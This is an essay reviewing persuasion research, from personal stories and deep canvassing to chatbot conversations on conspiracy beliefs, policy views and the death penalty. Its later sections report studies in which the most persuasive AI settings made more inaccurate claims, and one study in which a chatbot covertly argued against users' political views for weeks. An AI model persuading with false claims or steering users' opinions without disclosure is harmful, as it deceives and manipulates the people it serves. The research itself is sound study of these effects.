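People respect political opponents more when those opponents explain their views with a personal experience instead of facts. But a person can respect an opponent without agreeing, so this doesn't show that personal experiences change positions. In several field experiments on that question, a conversation of about ten minutes that included personal stories shifted positions slightly, and the change lasted for weeks or months.

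### Respect for opponents

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 251 people what would make them respect someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. About 56% mentioned facts and statistics, and 21% mentioned personal experience.

Most of the paper's 15 studies suggest the opposite. In a typical one, participants gave their position on gun policy and then read about someone who disagreed with them. This opponent relied either on facts or on a personal experience, such as their young daughter being hit by a stray bullet. Participants rated how rational the opponent seemed and how willing they were to respect that person, for example by being considerate of their point of view. The table shows average respect ratings in six of the studies, and the last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

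| Study | Personal experience | Facts | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, coal and guns (177 people) | 4.90 | 4.46 | 0.38 |
| Guns, experience involving harm (255) | 5.34 | 3.95 | 0.96 |
| Guns, real experiences and real statistics (1,565) | 4.71 | 4.28 | 0.30 |
| *New York Times* opinion articles on guns (425) | 5.43 | 4.61 | 0.54 |
| Guns, opponent is a Black woman (1,897) | 5.40 | 5.05 | 0.29 |
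| Immigration (1,412) | 4.64 | 4.04 | 0.41 |

The difference was 0.3 to 0.4 SD in the two largest gun studies and the immigration study, which are the best guide to its size. Kubin and colleagues also report a combined standardized effect of 1.86 for respect, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the individual studies.

The effect also appeared outside written descriptions. In North Carolina, 153 people discussed guns with a member of the research team whom they took for a passerby. Coders who didn't know the purpose of each conversation judged that participants treated this person with more respect when the conversation was about experiences. Comments on YouTube videos about abortion were more positive when the video told a personal story. The result was weaker in 137 television interviews in which CNN hosts questioned conservatives or Fox News hosts questioned liberals. Hosts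 treated guests who shared experiences as more rational, but the researchers found no overall effect on respect.

Some experiences earned more respect than others. An opponent of gun control who had used a gun to protect their family from an intruder scored 5.34, while one who had taken a firearm safety course scored 4.55. Suffering that had nothing to do with guns, such as a bankruptcy, earned no more respect than facts. People gave the most respect to an opponent who had suffered personally, less to one whose friend or relative had suffered, and the least to one who had only read about such a case.

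Personal experiences earned more respect than facts only in moral disagreements. In a study of 508 people, Kubin and colleagues compared disagreements about moral subjects, such as gun policy, with disagreements about nonmoral ones, such as blenders. Facts earned as much respect as experiences when the subject wasn't moral or when the two people already agreed.

### Why people doubt an opponent's facts

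Kubin and colleagues think personal experiences earn respect because they are harder to doubt than facts, which makes the speaker seem more rational. In one study, participants doubted a statement most when a moral opponent supported their view with facts. The ratings fit this explanation, but the researchers measured doubt, perceived rationality and respect in the same people at the same time, so participants who already respected an opponent may have been more willing to believe them.

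In the immigration study, people even rated one person's experience as truer than a scientist's own research. The average ratings were 4.77 for the experience, 4.47 for the research and 3.75 for facts from an ordinary person. Participants saw the scientist as at least as rational as the person with the experience but respected the scientist slightly less. Those who strongly believed in the value of science respected the two equally.

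It can be reasonable to doubt an opponent's facts more than their experiences. If a stranger says that an intruder broke into their home, they are describing something they saw, and burglaries are common. If they say that murder rates were 19.3% higher under the federal assault weapons ban, one of the real statistics in the gun study, they may be repeating a number that an advocacy group picked. But the burglary is very weak evidence about whether guns prevent more deaths than they cause, so a listener can be right to believe the story and still have almost no reason to change their view of the policy.

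### How stories and facts affect the speaker's image

Clark and colleagues found that statistics made a speaker seem more competent than stories did, which appears to conflict with the finding that experiences make opponents seem rational. The difference may come from the topic. In one experiment, 235 students read a conversation in which John asks Dave about opening a bank account. Dave either says that 80% of the bank's customers are satisfied or describes how a banker saved his friend thousands of dollars on a loan.

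On five-point scales, participants rated Dave warmer when he told the story than when he gave the statistic (3.80 versus 3.70), but less competent (3.38 versus 3.65). Choosing a bank isn't a moral disagreement, though, and participants had no reason to doubt Dave's numbers. In two further experiments, participants preferred to cooperate with people who had told stories, but for competitive tasks they chose partners who had used statistics.

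Speakers can combine facts with personal stories. Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski (2023), in *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, ran four studies on gun and climate policy in the United States and Germany. When journalists or social media users added an opponent's personal experiences to the facts, readers became more tolerant of political opponents and less likely to dehumanize them. In Germany, this effect appeared only among people with more extreme attitudes.

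### What happens in a deep canvassing conversation

None of these studies of respect shows that people changed their positions, and Kubin and colleagues chose not to study persuasion in their 2021 paper. To test whether stories change positions, researchers have mainly used deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, personal conversations with voters instead of reciting a short pitch.

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe conversations about immigrants living in the United States without legal permission. They went roughly as follows:

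1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for the voter's view on a policy, and asks what the voter sees as the considerations on each side.
2. The canvasser listens with interest and doesn't criticize anything the voter says, even if it is hostile to immigrants.
3. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are an immigrant, and asks about the voter's own experiences with immigrants.
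4. The canvasser asks the voter to describe a time when they badly needed compassion and someone showed it. The two then discuss what these stories might mean for the issue.
5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains why they support the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

Canvassers hope that voters will say for themselves what the stories imply, because people may find their own conclusions less threatening than a stranger's. Kalla and Broockman also expected stories to provoke fewer objections than arguments.

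### The first reliable test

Deep canvassing first attracted wide attention through a 2014 paper in the journal *Science*, which reported that a short conversation could lastingly change opinions about gay marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla discovered problems with the study while trying to repeat it. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), the journal retracted the paper after its first author admitted falsifying some of the details.

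Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested a similar conversation themselves in *Durably reducing transphobia*. They worked with campaigners in Miami-Dade County, Florida, which had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that seemed unrelated to any campaign, and 1,825 responded. They randomly assigned these people to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling, and 501 of them came to the door.

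The conversation about transgender people made voters about 10 points warmer toward them on a 100-point "feeling thermometer". The effect lasted through four follow-up surveys over the next three months. Both transgender and other canvassers were effective.

The evidence about the law itself is weaker. The first two surveys found no difference in support. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the third survey onward. Support was then 0.36 points higher in the canvassed group, on a scale from −3 to 3. After three months the difference was 0.30 points, which was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, a more lenient standard that counts effects in only one direction.

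### Testing conversations without stories

That experiment compared a whole conversation with one about recycling, so any part of the conversation could have been responsible for the effect. Kalla and Broockman addressed this in 2018 in Tennessee and two parts of California. Some voters had the full conversation about immigration. Others had a shorter one with the same arguments and corrections but no exchange of stories, and the rest talked briefly about an unrelated subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 voters, who answered surveys for up to six months afterward.

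Two other experiments concerned transgender people. In one, some voters exchanged stories with the canvasser and watched a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's restroom. Other voters only watched and discussed the video. In the other experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by telephone.

The table compares these results with the Florida experiment. Each effect combines policy positions with feelings about the group. Some people refused to talk, so the last column gives the estimated effect on those who began the conversation.

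| Conversation | Everyone reached (SD) | People who began the conversation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Florida | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, with stories | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants, without stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, shared stories and video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, video story only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, stories by telephone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

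The conversation about immigrants had no detectable effect without the stories. With them, the share of policies favorable to immigrants that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. These conversations took place while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. The combined effect on policy positions was still 0.08 standard deviations in the final survey, about four and a half months later. In the transgender experiments, the effects also stayed similar after people watched an advertisement for the other side.

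The later effects were about half as large as the one in Florida. Kalla and Broockman think this is because the Florida campaigners had much more experience. Chance may have contributed too, since small experiments with striking results often overestimate the true effect.

### Is it the story or the listening?

The full conversation about immigrants lasted 11 minutes on average and the version without stories only 5, so the extra time could have mattered. The shorter version also left out much of the nonjudgmental listening along with the stories. *Listen for a change?* reports an experiment that separated the two. Professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 Americans about illegal immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a story about an immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practiced good listening.

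The story changed positions and reduced prejudice, and the effect was still present five weeks later. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser but didn't make the story more persuasive, which weakens the case for relying on listening alone. The newspaper columnist Monbiot (2026) might be read as making that case in *Hear This*, where he argues that "Radical Listening" could transform politics.

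Voters may not need to tell their own stories either. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2021) compared three uses of stories in three field studies and a survey experiment. Canvassers can ask voters to recall a similar experience of their own, ask them to talk about someone they know from the group, or tell them about a group member's experience. The third, which the researchers call perspective-getting, was enough for a lasting effect, and leaving out the other two didn't make the conversations less effective.

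Asking people to recall their own experiences may even do harm. *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* describes two survey experiments, with 1,291 and 1,587 American adults, in which some people wrote about a time they had faced discrimination. The exercise didn't reduce hostile attitudes toward transgender people, and it seemed to make some participants more negative. Writing by oneself is different from talking to a canvasser, but the result fits the finding that hearing about someone else's experience matters more than recalling one's own.

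Canvassers also hear stories. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman draw on three real campaigns to argue that activists can become less hostile to the other side after hearing their opponents' perspectives.

### Arguing from the listener's values

A persuader can also argue for the same policy from values the listener already holds, an approach called moral reframing that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed. Someone might present same-sex marriage to conservatives as a way to strengthen families, or military spending to liberals as a way to increase social equality. This avoids refuting a reason the listener doesn't care about. Most experiments have found that moral reframing helps, though some have not.

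It is hard to know which values matter to a stranger. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, researchers worked with 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights. The canvassers listened for each voter's values and then chose arguments to match. Among 1,034 voters, the conversations greatly increased interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they also changed policy positions.

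An earlier experiment with long conversations about abortion found no effect. The contrast suggests that matching arguments to values helped, but the two campaigns may have differed in other ways. The greater interest in taking action could also have come from people who already supported abortion rights, in which case the campaign motivated them without changing their views.

Campaigners who guess a person's moral values from their politics will often guess wrong. In three experiments on climate change with 3,455 participants, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found that most liberals and conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Earlier researchers had assumed, for instance, that conservatives would respond to appeals to purity. Matching the message to each person's own top value only modestly increased climate concern and related attitudes.

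If most people already care about others' suffering, a story about harm may reach both sides without any reframing. That would fit Kubin and colleagues' finding that experiences involving harm earned the most respect from both liberals and conservatives. Reframing also takes skill. *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention* (Selterman, Welker and Duong, 2025) found that people reframed more accurately after a training program.

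### Stories and philosophical arguments about giving

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared a personal story with the kind of storyless argument philosophers often use to try to change moral behavior. Some participants read about Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl whose family a charity had rescued from forced labor in a sand mine. Others read an argument based on the philosopher Peter Singer's view that people have a duty to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. A third group read both texts, and a control group read part of a middle school physics book.

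Every participant then had a 10% chance of receiving $10 and decided how much of it to give to charity if they won. *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), Schwitzgebel's account of the work, reports that people who read the argument gave about $4, the same as those who read the physics text. People who read the story gave about $1 more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. Attitudes toward giving followed the same pattern.

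This needn't conflict with Maier and colleagues' failure to replicate the identifiable victim effect, because they compared one victim with statistics. People can donate more after reading a moving story than after reading a physics text, even if the story does no better than a good statistic.

The comparison may also have been unfair to arguments. The researchers chose from about 200 stories on charities' websites, which fundraisers had already tried to make moving. The version of Singer's argument they used told readers it was wrong not to donate and compared a gift with the price of a restaurant meal. The philosopher Matthew Lindauer, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested readers might have felt scolded. He also pointed out that Mamtha's story had specific details and a happy ending, which an argument could include too.

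Before publishing these results, Schwitzgebel had wondered whether his team's arguments failed because they weren't convincing enough. In 2019 and 2020, he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for an argument that would raise donations. They wanted entries that didn't rely heavily on emotion or storytelling, although Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity* notes that even a plain description of suffering can be emotional. Some entries increased giving, and Lindauer and Singer wrote the winner. When Schwitzgebel and his colleagues added winning arguments to their own experiments, one experiment suggested that the best arguments might do about as well as some of the stories, but its samples were too small to confirm this.

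Other researchers also found that an argument based on Singer's reasoning increased donations (*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*). Schwitzgebel now gives arguments more credit. Bauer (2025), in *Talk*, announced that Schwitzgebel and Kirstan Brodie would present a paper titled "Philosophical Arguments Can Boost Charitable Giving".

Stories still raised donations more consistently than arguments in these experiments, and the effect of arguments depended more on how they were written. But few people oppose helping poor children, so participants didn't have to give up a position to donate. The experiments show that stories can motivate people to act on a value they probably already hold, which is easier than changing their minds about a contested policy.

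### Small effects and high costs

Deep canvassing takes a lot of time for what it achieves. In the immigration experiment, the full conversation raised the average share of policies that people supported at all by 2.2 percentage points, an estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the estimate is right, canvassers would have to reach about 45 people to gain one extra supporter for a typical policy. At 11 minutes each, that is more than eight hours of conversation, not counting training, travel or time spent on the roughly 70% of people on the list whom canvassers never reached.

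Kalla and Broockman accept that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to shift public opinion noticeably. But the alternatives may be worse. As Monbiot notes, Kalla and Broockman's earlier review of ordinary campaign contact and advertising in American general elections put the best estimate of the persuasive effect at zero. Conversations that used only a video story were about three minutes shorter and seemed to work as well, though the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. Researchers have also tried using chatbots, which cost much less per conversation.

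The successful conversations also covered a narrow range of issues. Most concerned transgender people and immigrants, two groups whose members can describe how a policy affects them. Kalla and Broockman don't know whether the method would work for a subject such as climate change, where fewer people have a relevant personal story. Nearly all the participants were American. The surveys measured what people said, so they don't show whether anyone voted differently.

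### Whose experiences count?

People who respect personal experience can also give too much weight to unrepresentative cases. In the gun studies, the parent whose daughter was struck by a stray bullet and the homeowner who scared off an intruder both earned respect, although their stories support opposite policies. Neither story shows how often such events happen. If listeners treat the more moving story as stronger evidence, they may choose a worse policy.

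Kubin and colleagues suggest starting a conversation with personal experiences to build respect, then introducing facts when it turns to policy details. That order could help people consider statistics they would otherwise dismiss. It doesn't help when one side's evidence isn't something a person can recount from experience. For example, a man freed from death row after a wrongful conviction can describe what happened to him, but if executions did deter murder, the people they saved couldn't describe it because they would never know they had been saved.

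## What happens when people are given much more evidence?

People change their minds more when they get a lot of evidence that addresses their own reasons. In experiments, talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth and moved opinions on policy by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. Factual arguments worked better than stories in these conversations, but false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. In ordinary life, people rarely get this much evidence about a subject they didn't choose. A chatbot that mentioned a policy only in passing hardly changed anyone's view.

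### Is the usual evidence too thin?

Most experiments on resistance to evidence give people a graph, a paragraph or a couple of short reports. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggests that such evidence often fails because there is too little of it and it doesn't address a person's own reasons. Conspiracy believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory because of different evidence, so a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

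Conspiracy theories are a hard test of this idea. Many psychologists think people believe them to satisfy a need, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group. If so, facts shouldn't weaken these beliefs much.

Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, to produce a different rebuttal for each person. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them.
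2. The model summarized the theory in a short statement, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The model received the person's reasons and rating, then tried to change their mind over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to it about something else.
4. Participants rated the same statement again.

The two experiments involved 2,190 believers, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Among people who discussed their theory, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both experiments, they lost about a fifth of their original belief.

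When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment ten days and two months later, they found no detectable change in their beliefs since the conversation. Even if everyone who didn't answer had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations also worked on divisive political subjects. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group. People who called their theory extremely important to their worldview changed less, by about 5.8 points, though this estimate is imprecise (0.3 to 11.4).

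Costello and colleagues report these effects as 1.15 and 0.79 SD, which makes them look larger than they would on an ordinary opinion scale. They included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, which kept the starting answers close together and the SD small. On a scale with an SD of 30, the same changes would be 0.56 and 0.41 SD. Those are still large effects, but most participants kept believing their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

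These were also changes in belief, not in political positions, which can rest partly on values.

### Which part of the conversation mattered?

A chatbot differs from a leaflet in many ways besides the evidence it provides. It is polite, it answers objections, and people may think it is neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, and the table shows its main versions.

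| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The chatbot tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the chatbot will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| The chatbot uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

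Only the version without facts was clearly less effective than the standard one. The other features may still have made some difference, because each comparison could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points.

In the version without facts, the chatbot still told participants that their theory was false, then used analogies, stories about false beliefs and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The result favors facts over stories and appeals to empathy. But this version removed specific facts, sources and logical argument all at once, so the experiment can't show which of the three was needed to persuade people.

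When asked what had persuaded them, participants mostly mentioned facts and logic, though such self-reports are unreliable.

In a second experiment with 903 participants, Costello and colleagues tested whether people needed a conversation. Some participants received a single message that answered their own reasons for their belief. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a conversation about something else. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a range from 58% to 101%.

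Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boissin et al. in which belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people weren't simply deferring to a machine. Across three experiments, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, but it was still about 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust.

The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject any evidence against a belief that matters to their group. In the second experiment, the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared their theory still changed by 7.3 points more than the control group. However, they read the rebuttal alone. Someone who admitted a change of mind to friends or family might face disapproval, which this experiment couldn't measure.

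### What if few facts are available?

A language model can draw on decades of evidence against old conspiracy theories, but much less is available in the first days after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested chatbots with people who suspected a conspiracy. The first involved 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second involved 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both began within a week of the event.

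Talking to the chatbot lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting, compared with a conversation about something else. The researchers also gave some participants a list of the facts then available. The chatbot lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, which implies the list lowered it by only about one point. Even a list of the main facts may do little if it doesn't respond to a person's reasons.

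The chatbot had almost no information about the man who shot Trump, so it used fewer factual arguments than it did against older theories. It more often pointed out how little anyone knew yet, asked questions and recommended reliable sources. People can therefore become less sure of a theory without learning a decisive fact against it, perhaps because they notice that their belief goes further than the evidence.

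Later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had discussed the first attempt with the chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no effect on suspicions about an attack on a Michigan church (−0.5 points, with a range from −3.3 to 2.4). Participants' general belief in conspiracy theories was slightly lower, but the difference was barely distinguishable from zero.

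### Can more evidence change political positions?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether chatbots can change people's positions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments covering 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a language model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

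The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The table compares each with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The last column shows the average number of checkable factual claims the model made in the third experiment.

| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the plain instruction, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
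| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Argue in the style of a parliamentary debate | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Be as persuasive as possible | | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values (moral reframing) | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then argue (deep canvassing) | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Factual argument moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with the control group, and the plain instruction moved it by 8.3. Storytelling did up to 0.8 points better or worse than the plain instruction in the separate experiments, with no consistent pattern, so its effect was also about 8.3 points.

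On a scale with an SD of 30, the gap between facts and stories would be about 0.08 SD, which is larger than the average difference in Xu's meta-analysis but still small. Even deep canvassing, the least effective strategy, moved opinion by almost seven points. Most of the effect came from having any persuasive conversation rather than from the choice of strategy.

A true story from a person at the door may work better than one a chatbot makes up, so these results don't show that human canvassers should stop telling stories. The storytelling instruction asked the model to share personal experiences, which it doesn't have. Canvassers told voters about real people, mostly to reduce prejudice against a group, while the chatbot discussed hundreds of policies.

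Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether tailoring arguments helps. In some conversations, they gave the model information about the participant, such as their earlier opinion and their reasons for it. This added only about 0.4 points on average. The result may not show that evidence can work without addressing a person's own reasons, because participants could mention their reasons in any conversation and the model could then respond to them. The study *When Information Affects Attitudes* controlled more directly which belief an argument addressed, and people changed more when it was the belief most important to their position.

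Conversation helped more than it had with conspiracy theories. It was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message in one experiment and 52% more persuasive in another. This may be partly because a nine-minute conversation has room for more arguments than a 200-word message.

### Does the number of claims explain the effect?

Hackenburg and colleagues think factual argument worked best because it contained the most information. They measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a persuasive conversation. This measure includes statements like "the prison population doubled in 20 years" but not opinions like "prisons are cruel". GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, counted the claims, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

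Strategies with more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The estimate is imprecise because the researchers compared only eight strategies, even though they had data from thousands of conversations.

They also estimated that each extra claim went with a rise of 0.30 points in persuasion. In the third experiment, the factual instruction produced 17.5 more claims than the plain one. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been 5.3 points more persuasive, but the difference was 2.8 points. Additional claims probably matter less once a person has heard many.

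The type of claim must matter too. When instructed to show that other people agreed, the model made 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as under the plain instruction, but was 0.9 points less persuasive in that experiment. The debate instruction produced almost the same number of claims and made the model 1.2 points more persuasive than the plain one did. Reasons for a policy may persuade people more than figures on how many others support it.

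*Just the Facts* is further evidence that the number of claims alone doesn't determine how much people change their minds. When Costello and colleagues asked for shorter replies, the number of claims fell from about 26 to 18 per conversation, but the effect on belief didn't detectably shrink. A few facts may be enough if they answer the right question.

### Do the claims have to be true?

The chatbots were more persuasive in settings that made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings again agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share was only 62%, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, showed a similar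 drop.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also made about four times as many claims, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Falsehood itself probably didn't make the chatbots more persuasive. In one test, a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than when it was told to use real facts. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Also, among settings with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive.

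A more likely explanation is that a model that tries to produce 20 or 30 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. Listeners can't check the claims, so false ones persuade about as well as true ones. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

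People in these conversations are therefore persuaded by the appearance of evidence, which makes it harder to use the results to show that people respond well to facts. Under Bayes' rule, a claim should change a listener's mind only to the extent that its source is likely to be right. If people accept true and false claims alike, they may be open to evidence without being good at judging it.

### Chatbots against expert humans

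If the amount of information matters, a chatbot has an advantage because it can write much faster than a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policies. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.

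The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic. The chatbots moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers who raised money for charities moved it by 6.9.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the chatbot and see what it would have written in their place. Afterward, they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance. The chatbot was still 4.1 points ahead.

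The gap between the chatbot and the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the chatbot to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When it wrote 55 words and took about 92 seconds, as the debaters did, the difference was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The limit changed more than the number of claims. Participants rated the slower chatbot's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. The contest also suited chatbots because everyone had to type, and a debater could speak far more than 55 words in 92 seconds.

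In about 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison doesn't fairly test each method, but it gives no sign that stories would have closed the gap.

Most of the change in people's positions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

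The effects on conspiracy beliefs lasted much better over two months. Perhaps people who drop a conspiracy theory rarely hear new arguments for it, while they keep hearing both sides of a policy debate. Or they may find it easier to remember one fact that answered their main reason for a belief than a long list of facts about a policy. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

### How often do people meet the evidence?

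Participants in all these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject for several minutes, usually for pay. In ordinary life, they could have changed the subject or never raised it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this freedom matters.

The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. It didn't tell users it was doing this. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about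 basic income at the end.

| Treatment | Effect on views of basic income | Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of occasional, unannounced argument | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect, partly because 40% of people with the persuasive chatbot never encountered basic income. The researchers had picked the topic because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. When few users had encountered it after five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the service. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

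Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Having the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who heard at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people it reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 SD

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they did not change their views more than that group did.

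Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. In the brief mentions, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Forgetting may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the brief mentions were weeks old. Among people with whom the chatbot had an opening to raise the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. That group wasn't random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

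Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though it mentioned politics only occasionally. They might object if a chatbot raised politics more often or argued harder.

People seldom bring up politics with chatbots themselves. On the researchers' service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. A person could easily use a chatbot every day for months without encountering an argument about the death penalty.

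In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla tested much longer exposure by paying regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for up to seven hours a week. The viewers were mostly committed partisans, and many distrusted CNN. They still learned about events that CNN had covered more than Fox News, including the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of their political attitudes became more moderate. When the payments ended, most went back to their old viewing habits, and the effects largely faded.

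## What has changed minds about capital punishment?

Support for the death penalty in the United States fell from 80% in 1994 to 49% in October 2026, according to Gallup. Evidence about deterrence probably had little to do with the recent part of that fall, since about as many people believe in deterrence now as in 2015. College courses and short experiments show that information can lower support, but students who took one set of courses later moved back toward their old views. News about innocent people on death row is a more likely cause of the long decline, but it spread while crime was falling, and polls can't separate the effects of the two.

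### Where opinion stands

Gallup has asked Americans about the death penalty since 1936. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that support has fallen below 50% for the first time since 1971. Of the 1,200 adults polled, 45% were opposed, according to *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026). The lowest support on record is 42%, in 1966.

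Pew Research Center got a very different answer three months earlier. In *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, Oliphant and Cerda (2026) report that 66% of 3,554 adults were in favor and 32% were opposed. Support was 6 points higher than Pew found in 2021 and about the same as in 2019 and 2020.

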